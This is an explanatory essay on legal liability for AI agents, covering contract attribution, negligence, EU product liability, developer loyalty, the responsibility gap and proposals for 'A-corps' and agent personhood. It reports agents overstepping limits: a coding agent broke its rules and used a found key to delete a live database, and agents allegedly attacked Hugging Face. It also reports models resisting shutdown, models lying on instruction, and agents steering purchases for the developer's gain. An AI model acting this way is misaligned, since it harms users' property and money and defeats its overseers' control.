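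Nearly every state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. It allows two electronic agents to form a contract between their principals even if no human knew about the deal or read its terms. The official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters thought such programs might one day learn and act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

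These statutes prevent the bicycle buyer from escaping a deal merely because the seller's agent made it. They give less guidance on when an action is attributable to somebody. Attribution is easy if the seller set up the agent and told it to find a buyer, but harder if a thief was using her agent or a fault had removed her instructions. If the buyer made her agent accept £50 by planting an instruction in a message, the law on fraud should keep him from enforcing the sale, whatever the statutes provide about attribution.

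The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has force only in countries that adopt it. It lets the parties agree how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. The model law also has a rule for surprises. The other side can't rely on an action if two conditions hold:

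1. the person who used the system could not reasonably have expected the action, and
2. the other side knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it.

Suppose the furniture shop's agent sells a £900 sofa for £450. Shops often hold half-price sales, so the customer has no reason to suspect a mistake and can keep the sofa at that price. If the agent had charged £9, she should have realised that something had gone wrong, and the second condition would be met. The first condition is less certain, because a shop that lets a language model set prices has probably read that such models sometimes set absurd ones. As more of these incidents become public, shops will find it harder to show that they could not have expected the next one.

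Some companies honour a wrong price anyway. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who used AI for customer service and honoured the wrong prices it quoted. If a human salesman had quoted them, honouring them would be ratification. If DeMott is right that software is only a tool, it may be simpler to say that the company itself agreed to the price.

The second condition is difficult to apply when both sides use agents, because no human may have seen the price in time to suspect it. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in 2020 after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange called Quoine led programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and the trader who had profited sued. The court considered what the trader's programmer knew when he wrote the program. He had set an extreme price as a precaution and had not known that anyone would accept it by mistake,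 so the court let the trades stand.

That approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but the people who built a language model did not have any particular sale in mind. The closest equivalent is probably the customer's instructions to her agent. "Find me a sofa under £500" suggests nothing improper, but "buy anything that looks mispriced before the shop notices" would be good evidence that she meant to profit from mistakes.

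### Harm outside a contract

Agents can also harm people who have no contract with their principals. In *negligence*, the general tort of carelessness, the injured person must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and broke it, causing a foreseeable kind of harm. A company whose agent did something bizarre may argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that this reply fails because published incidents have put companies on notice that agents sometimes act unpredictably, exceeding their instructions and doing irreversible things. Only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), which they cite, a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole and was burned in an explosion. He won because burns from an unguarded lamp were foreseeable, even though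 the explosion was not.

The argument is strong where an agent has dangerous access. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It found a key to the company's cloud storage in an unrelated file and used the key to delete a storage volume. In about nine seconds, the company lost its live database and the backups. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the storage provider did not ask for a second confirmation.

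Nobody could have predicted that chain of events, but losing data is an obvious risk of leaving a master key where software can find it. *Acting with AI*, a paper on tort law, lists factors a court might consider: control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and deviation from the task. In the PocketOS case, some of these favour the company and others count against it. The agent deviated badly from its task, which helps PocketOS if a rental company sues it. But PocketOS controlled where the key was, and its customers relied on it to keep their data. PocketOS could try to pass some of the blame to the storage provider or the coding agent's maker.

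Baker McKenzie explains that under AB 316, a California law enacted in 2025, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the kind of argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. The law doesn't make anyone liable without fault, because the injured person still has to prove her claim, and defendants can still make other arguments about causation, foreseeability and shared blame. The argument by Blycha and colleagues would matter most to foreseeability.

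According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta's accusations concern 700 AI agents that allegedly attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It adds that the hacked company pays for the clean-up. No court has ruled on the state's claims. Because OpenAI was running its own tests, the dispute will probably be more about how much care such tests require than about whose agents they were.

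Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, largely shares DeMott's view of what an agent is. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to language that makes AI systems sound like people, because it can shield companies from liability. He argued that people don't blame a tool that has only followed an instruction. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ferguson wants to enforce existing consumer protection law before asking for new powers, and that the agency has opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic.

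Ferguson does not hold developers responsible for everything. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented when the agency penalised Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews, because he thought the possibility that customers would misuse the tool did not justify a penalty. The agency withdrew the penalty in December 2025. Brinsa infers that Ferguson looks for direction, knowledge and control, and stresses that his remarks are not law.

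Ferguson also said that when companies claim an AI got out of control, the records show that the AI followed its instructions. PocketOS is a counterexample, since its agent broke written rules. The better argument for holding the company responsible is that it gave the software its access, regardless of what the software did with it.

Hacking law may have a gap for AI agents. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits agents badly, because it applies to a person who accesses a computer intentionally. If a company's agents break into a computer and no human meant them to, it may be hard to find anyone with the required intent. The victim may still be able to claim damages for negligence, which doesn't require intent.

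### The EU's rules on defective products

Proving carelessness is hard for someone who can't see how an agent works. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove it for some kinds of harm. Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. Software, including AI, counts as a product whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud.

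The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once she has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it.

Blycha and colleagues note that one provision requires a court to consider a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on the market, which is especially relevant to persistent agents. A developer might therefore be liable for an agent that was safe when sold but developed a dangerous habit in its third month. The developer would probably argue that the agent learned the habit from the user's own notes.

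The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but not property or data used only for work. It also excludes purely financial losses, such as Moffatt's overpayment and the loss in the idle builder example. Many of the mistakes that agents make when they buy, sell and promise things cause only financial losses, so the directive will do little about them. The European Commission had proposed a companion law to make negligence claims over AI easier but withdrew it in 2025, so national law still governs those claims.

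### One mistaken order

Suppose a woman in Dublin asks her agent to order 12 litres of oil for the wooden floor in her flat, at €15 a litre. The agent misplaces a decimal point and orders 120 litres from an online shop. She pays €1,800 instead of €180, and the shop delivers all 120 litres.

Under contract law, she is bound by the order. She set up the agent and had it shop for her, and decorators do buy that much oil, so the shop had no reason to suspect a mistake. If the agent had ordered 12,000 litres for a third-floor flat, the shop should have asked about it, and she could argue that the shop was not entitled to rely on the order.

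An older EU rule that normally lets consumers cancel an online purchase within 14 days helps her more than anything written for AI. She can return the oil and pay for the van. If she were a decorator buying for her business, she would not have this right and would have to keep the oil. She might instead claim the €1,620 from the agent's provider, but its terms probably make her responsible for whatever the agent buys, as Grok Bot's do. An Irish court could strike out such a term if it was unfair to a consumer.

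To succeed in negligence, she would have to show that the developer was careless, for instance because it knew that its agent misplaced decimal points and had not fixed the fault. Even then, courts in Ireland and other common-law countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss. Her position would be stronger if the agent had reported that it had ordered 12 litres, and she had then gone on holiday and missed the deadline for returning the goods. She could then argue that she had relied on a false statement from a company she was paying, which would make her case more like Moffatt.

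She cannot recover the cost of the extra oil under product liability law. The result could be different if the agent had ordered the wrong product, such as a cleaner meant for stone, and it had ruined her floor. Because the floor is property, she could claim the cost of repairing it from the developer without proving carelessness. The developer might reply that the cleaner caused the damage and the agent merely chose it, or that she should have read the label. Courts have not yet decided how far liability for defective software extends to a bad purchase.

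| Route | Who probably pays for the extra oil | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the shop | She does | She returns it in time, or the shop should have noticed |
| Contract with the agent's provider | She does | A court strikes out the provider's terms |
| Negligence | She does | The provider misinformed her and she relied on it |
| Product liability | She does | The order damages her property |

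### Developers as shadow principals

The company that developed an AI agent may pay nothing for its own mistake, even when the person affected made none. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls developers the "shadow principals" of their agents and argues that agency law has no adequate way of dealing with them. Agency law is built around a representative who acts for the user. In practice, the developer shapes what the agent does throughout, extensively though not completely, and neither the user nor the third party can see how.

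*AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human representative who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty and could owe her the $25 difference. If the law treats the agent as merely her tool, she has made an ordinary purchase at $450.

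In a related argument against Perplexity, Amazon said the assistant's actions should count as Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers sent the assistant instructions for navigating the store, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The Ninth Circuit found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for AI agents, and based its decision on which computer had contacted Amazon's. That may be a sensible reading of a criminal statute, but it doesn't establish who should compensate a shopper if the servers steer her to a more expensive product.

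Developers and carmakers both influence how their products behave, but there is a stronger case for calling a developer a shadow principal. A developer can change an agent's behaviour overnight and may earn money from the purchases it makes, while a carmaker doesn't usually choose the driver's route or take a commission from the restaurant where the driver stops. Product liability already deals with bad design, but it would not recover the $25, which is a purely financial loss.

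Lee wants to adapt agency law to developers. One possibility is to treat the developer as the user's legal agent and the software as the developer's tool. Blycha and colleagues cite a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a claim proceed on the basis that Workday had acted as the legal agent of employers who used its software. Workday is a company with assets, so DeMott's objections to treating software as an agent don't apply to it. The ruling came early in a discrimination case and falls far short of establishing a general duty of loyalty. Under such a duty, though, the developer would owe the shopper her $25 unless she had signed away that right.

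A duty of loyalty is less help to the woman with the floor oil, because nobody earned a commission from the misplaced decimal point. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, which calls the American position unsettled, suggests asking who was in the best position to prevent the harm. The developer could correct the fault once for all its customers. The woman could not have known about the fault, but she could have set a spending limit of €200, which would have stopped the order.

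## Whether the agent itself should answer

The law can make the woman in Dublin pay for 120 litres of floor oil without finding that she did anything wrong. Blame is a separate question, and some philosophers think no human is to blame for certain acts of an AI agent. In response, several recent proposals would place duties on the agent itself.

### When nobody had control

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the *responsibility gap* in 2004. When a machine works as specified, people usually hold its operator responsible for the results, and when it doesn't, they may look to the manufacturer. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) explains this with the example of badly fitted brakes. Matthias argued that a machine that learns fits neither case. Its maker can't predict what it will learn and its operator can't closely control it, and it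 seems unfair to blame people for something they could neither foresee nor prevent.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, observed that when such a system fails, the blame still tends to fall on the human nearest to it, despite that person having had little control over it. She called this a *moral crumple zone*, because the person absorbs the blame and protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

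Suppose the architect's firm builds a twin of its senior draughtsman and lets it answer clients while he is on site. The twin promises a client that the draughtsman will file a planning application by Friday. Nobody tells him, he misses the deadline, and the delay costs the client £40,000.

Everyone involved can honestly say that they did not expect this promise. The draughtsman never saw it, the manager who put the twin to work was in another meeting, and the company that developed the model has never heard of the firm. This looks like Matthias's gap, but Elish's account is probably the better prediction of what would happen in the office. The client will write an angry email to the draughtsman, whose name was on the promise, and the manager may ask him why he wasn't watching his twin.

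Someone may still deserve blame. The manager could not have foreseen this particular promise, but she could have foreseen that a twin that talks to clients would make them promises, and she did not arrange for anyone to hear about them. A person can be held responsible for choosing to delegate. Someone who leaves a twelve-year-old in charge of a shop can be at fault for doing so, even without knowing which mistake the child will make.

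On this view, responsibility falls on whoever chose to delegate, to the extent that the choice was free and informed. The draughtsman is innocent if the firm built the twin without giving him a real say, but less so if he set it up himself to free up his afternoons. If the vendor assured the firm that its twins never make commitments, some of the blame moves to the vendor.

The reply is less convincing when the delegation was careful. The manager might have forbidden promises, tested the twin and read its messages every week, and a software fault might still have removed her instruction overnight, as one removed Paul's persona. It would be hard to blame her then. The firm could still owe the client money even if no one was to blame, because the law often makes employers pay for their staff's mistakes whether or not the employer was at fault.

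One way to judge whether the twin could take the blame is to apply the three conditions for moral responsibility that Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, takes from List and Pettit's *Group Agency*. The agent must face a choice between right and wrong, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to act on its judgment. Dai doubts that AI systems meet the third condition, because a system can represent one action as better without having the power to take it. This doubt is weaker for an agent with tools, such as the twin, than for a chatbot, because the twin could at least have declined to make the promise. But only the firm could have given it a way to pass the promise on to the draughtsman.

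### Agents that refuse illegal orders

A dishonest employer needs staff who will go along with the dishonesty. Any of them can refuse, and those who obey may face punishment themselves. Agents that carry out every instruction would remove this check.

Agency law developed on the assumption that human representatives have their own duty to obey the law, which helps to stop principals from profiting by harming others through them. To restore this safeguard, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that developers design agents to obey the law, and that the law impose duties on the agents directly without making them legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which restates and examines the proposal, explains that such an agent would reject an illegal action even if the action served its principal. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents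 Must Follow the Law*, think governments in particular should verify that agents will obey the law before entrusting them with power.

Some models already refuse to lie in simple cases, as the KnownLieBench customer service tests showed, but others lie when told to. A dishonest company can therefore look for an agent that obeys, unless the law requires all agents to refuse.

Laws that depend on context are harder for an agent to obey. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who leaves three agents to build a start-up. One collects data from websites whose terms may forbid it, another searches patents for ideas and may infringe them, and the third writes glowing forecasts for investors. Kolt calls such agents de facto subjects of law because their conduct either complies with the law or breaks it, even though they are not legal persons.

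Whether the forecasts amount to fraud would normally depend on what their author knew and intended. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that intent does not carry over straightforwardly to AI. For some grave risks, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act avoid this problem by applying a different test, which is whether the conduct would be a crime, such as extortion or theft, if a human had committed it. A court would still have to imagine what that human was thinking. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues also warn that conduct that is harmless when one person does it can do damage at an AI system's speed and scale, so a law-abiding agent could still cause harm.

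Law-following design would not have helped the draughtsman's client, because promising to file an application is legal. It would not compensate the client either, since the agent owns nothing. But it does add a safeguard without giving the firm anyone new to blame. If an agent broke the law, a court could treat that as evidence against the people who built it or put it to work.

### A company run by software

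In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) go further, and want agents to have something to lose. They imagine a man who lets Claude speed up his home internet. Claude starts 17 copies of itself and consults AI systems from other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells the man that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the plan.

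Arbel and colleagues find two problems of identity. Delegation tokens and Estonia's code address *thin identity*, which means connecting an agent's act to a human. *Thick identity* means working out which copies and programs pursue the same goals and so count as one agent. They consider thick identity necessary because humans can't supervise everything their agents do. If a Wal-Mart employee commits a murder that Wal-Mart could not have prevented, punishing only Wal-Mart would do little to deter other murderers.

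Arbel and colleagues illustrate thick identity with twin sisters, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame for whatever Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, then punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each is equally happy when the other succeeds, they can divide the crime and the punishment between them, so the law has to penalise both. Copies of a model could resemble the sisters in either case. They cite shutdown experiments from 2025 in which models that already resisted being switched off did so more often when told that the computer held the only copy of them. This suggests some models treat their copies as themselves, though the warning may just have made the shutdown sound more serious.

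Arbel and colleagues avoid having to settle this by proposing a new legal form, the "algorithmic corporation" or *A-corp*. Suppose the architect set one up for the draughtsman's twin:

1. She registers it, names herself publicly as its owner and puts in £5,000.
2. She gives the twin a digital key that lets it spend the money and make contracts for the A-corp. The twin can issue narrower permissions to other agents.
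3. Whatever an agent does with a valid permission counts as the A-corp's act, even if the agent misused it.
4. The client sues the A-corp over the missed deadline and can take what it owns.

An AI system needs money for computing power, so one that runs an A-corp has a reason to avoid lawsuits and to share the A-corp's key only with agents that pursue the same goals. A-corps that choose badly run out of money and close. Those that survive should behave like single agents, even though no official has had to decide how many agents each one contains. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require agents that take significant public actions to work through A-corps.

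They answer the objection that software cannot fear a penalty by arguing that it doesn't have to, because an agent that changes its plan when a tool is slow or expensive can also change it when breaking the law carries a penalty. They have built an online simulation in which readers can change the legal penalties and see how language models respond.

A simulation of this kind can show that a model takes account of a penalty it knows about. The result is weaker evidence about the draughtsman's twin, because the twin has no project of its own that a lawsuit next year would interrupt. It applies better to an agent that runs a shop for months and has to pay for its own computing.

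The money also belongs to the architect. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner might withdraw the money and close the A-corp rather than let the AI use it for its own goals. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it spend part of the money as it likes. Few firms will want to fund goals that nobody gave the software. If the owner doesn't fund them, a fine mainly hurts the owner, who could have been fined without an A-corp.

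### Personhood as a set of duties

The A-corp would be a legal person, but Arbel and colleagues do not claim that the software inside it is conscious or deserves rights. Leibo and colleagues generalise this approach. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society gives to something because doing so is useful, and they argue that a society can assign some of these without the others. For example, an agent could be sued and penalised without having a vote.

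Maritime law already lets a court arrest a ship that has caused damage if its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. The court can sell the ship unless the owner comes forward and settles the claim. In Roman law, a slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to do business with, and the fund limited what the owner had to pay. Leibo and colleagues suggest a digital version, in which agents must have registered money or insurance to cover the harm they might do.

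Leibo and colleagues are mainly concerned about agents without owners. Someone might build an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, then die, and years later the agent might injure somebody. The argument from delegation fails in this case because the person who delegated is dead. Leibo and colleagues expect such cases to become common. They may be right, but they give no figures, and the airline chatbots, twins and shopping assistants in use today have a person or company behind them to pursue.

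A ship is also more useful to a creditor than software is, because it is valuable, a court can find a buyer for it, and the owner can't make another overnight. The draughtsman's twin consists of text files that would be worth little to anyone else, and selling them would expose other clients' secrets. Leibo and colleagues recognise the problem of copies and compare an agent that restarts under a new name to a "phoenix company", which closes to escape its debts and reopens. They propose registering agents and having AI companies refuse to serve those that have lost their registration.

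That remedy might make much of the personhood unnecessary. If AI companies can check every agent's registration, they can also suspend an agent when its owner dies, until someone takes it over. Suspension would be disruptive if many people relied on the agent, for example to settle disputes, and a guardian with a fund might then be better. The insurance is useful in either case, and an owner can take it out without the agent being a legal person.

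### Responsible within a fiction

Fictionalism, discussed earlier in connection with game characters, lets people speak of an agent's responsibility without believing in it. Children who pretend that the living-room floor is lava really do jump from cushion to cushion, but nobody thinks they will burn. Fisher's *Fictionalism about Agentic AI* proposes treating AI agents in the same way. On this view, "The twin is responsible for the missed deadline" is literally false but can be true within the fiction. Fisher wants developers and deployers to declare the fiction so that users know they are dealing with an invented individual.

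In Fisher's main example, a psychiatrist follows an AI agent's advice and prescribes the wrong drug. If the psychiatrist and patient had regarded the agent as an oracle, they might not have questioned it, and nobody would know afterwards whom to hold responsible. If they had understood from the start that it was a fictional provider of care, they would have been more willing to question it, and the psychiatrist and the health system would take responsibility for its advice.

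If the firm announced that, according to its fiction, the twin owed the client £40,000, the client would be no better off, because a fictional debtor can't pay a real bill. Fisher accepts that an AI agent cannot truly be held accountable, and leaves designers and regulators to work out what holding it to account within the fiction would involve. In the psychiatric example, the doctor and the health system are really responsible, so the useful part of the declaration is the part that names them.

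Fisher also believes that the agent's fictional responsibility can sometimes help fill a gap. That is risky, because a company could write the fiction to suit itself and tell customers that only the agent answers for the agent's mistakes. A limited company is also a legal fiction in a sense, but it can pay people because the law lets it own a bank account.

### The shelter and its conditions

Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports a widespread worry among lawmakers and legal experts that personhood for AI would let companies escape responsibility. An A-corp shows how this could happen. The client can recover

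the smaller of (his loss, the A-corp's assets)

unless a court makes somebody else pay as well. With a loss of £40,000 and assets of £5,000, he is left £35,000 short. If the twin's promise had bound the firm directly, he could have claimed the whole amount from it.

The limit also weakens the architect's reasons to be careful. Suppose a daily list of the twin's promises would cost her £600 a year in staff time, and that without it there is a 10% chance each year of a £40,000 loss. If the firm has to pay the full loss, going without the list costs it £4,000 a year on average, so the list is well worth paying for. If only the £5,000 is at risk, the average cost is £500, and going without the list is cheaper. Requiring the A-corp to hold a little over £6,000 would make the list worthwhile again, but the client would still lose nearly £34,000. Paying him in full would require a fund or insurance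 of £40,000.

Arbel and colleagues reply that limited liability would not always protect the architect. A court could make her pay personally if she had put too little money into the A-corp, mixed its money with her own, ordered the wrongful act or been negligent. They add that where an owner could not have prevented the harm, making her pay deters nobody and may be unfair. But the client could do even less to prevent it, and somebody has to bear the loss. He would also have to prove her negligence, which he wouldn't need to do if the twin's promise bound her firm. Arbel and colleagues are open to unlimited liability if experience shows a need for it.

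The best argument for A-corps is that the law already limits liability in a similar way. Shareholders in a limited company normally lose only what they invested, which encourages people to start businesses. In return, the company has to register and keep its money separate from theirs, and courts can sometimes hold shareholders personally liable. An A-corp would be stricter in one respect, because its owners would be on public record, while many American states let the owners of limited liability companies stay anonymous.

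Limited liability protects a company's investors, but an employee who defrauds a customer is personally liable along with the company. In an A-corp, software may take the employee's place, and it has no money beyond the A-corp's own. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), which is sympathetic to legal status for AI, concedes that fines on companies ultimately work through people who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders.

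Suppliers can protect themselves against a thinly funded company by asking for payment in advance or a personal guarantee, but a pedestrian hit by the company's van has no such chance. Arbel and colleagues make the same point about accidents involving AI, which is a reason to require insurance wherever agents can harm people who never chose to deal with them.

Leibo and colleagues mention that, besides deterring, penalties can satisfy people's wish for justice, take a faulty agent out of use, or correct it. But a developer can withdraw or retrain an agent without anyone suing it first. Satisfying the wish for justice is more troubling, because deleting the twin might calm the client down while the manager who left it unsupervised escaped blame and carried on as before.

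### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have already settled this question by denying AI systems legal personhood. Idaho passed the first such law in July 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. North Dakota followed in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. WIRED (2026) counts 23 bills on the legal rights of AI systems since 2022, and quotes Tennessee's law as excluding "artificial intelligence, a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware", among other things.

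The earliest of these laws had little to do with AI. AI Frontiers describes Idaho's law as a response to environmentalism and animal rights, with AI added to a list that included animals and inanimate objects. A bill in Washington state followed a local vote to give the Snohomish River legal rights like those New Zealand gave the Whanganui River in 2017. Newer bills deal with AI directly. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from legal personhood, and Missouri's *HB 1769* would also bar them from being spouses.

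Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that the sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". The bill had not become law by September, when AI Frontiers still listed only the four states. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June.

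AI systems had no legal personhood before these laws, so the laws change little immediately and mainly stop judges from granting it. Critics object that the laws have no expiry date and that several bills also rule on whether AI can be conscious, which has little to do with who pays for an accident. The Regulatory Review suggests that Oklahoma could have made its bill lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it. Legislators can repeal a law at any time, but an expiry date would force them to reconsider it.

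The bans may not stop A-corps, because the legal person would be the company and not the software that runs it. According to AI Frontiers, the enacted laws don't address whether something that isn't a person can run a company. Other laws do, such as Delaware's requirement that a corporation's directors be human. Tennessee, which now denies personhood to algorithms, also recognises by statute "decentralized autonomous organizations", whose members can let software do much of the governing. Placing duties directly on agents, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, could be harder to reconcile with a ban, since legal personhood usually means being able to have duties as well as rights. A state could avoid the conflict by requiring developers to build agents that obey the law.

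A ban also leaves open which human or company should pay. In Tennessee, the draughtsman's client could not sue the twin before April 2026 and still cannot. He would still have to show that the twin's promise bound the firm, or that someone there had been careless.
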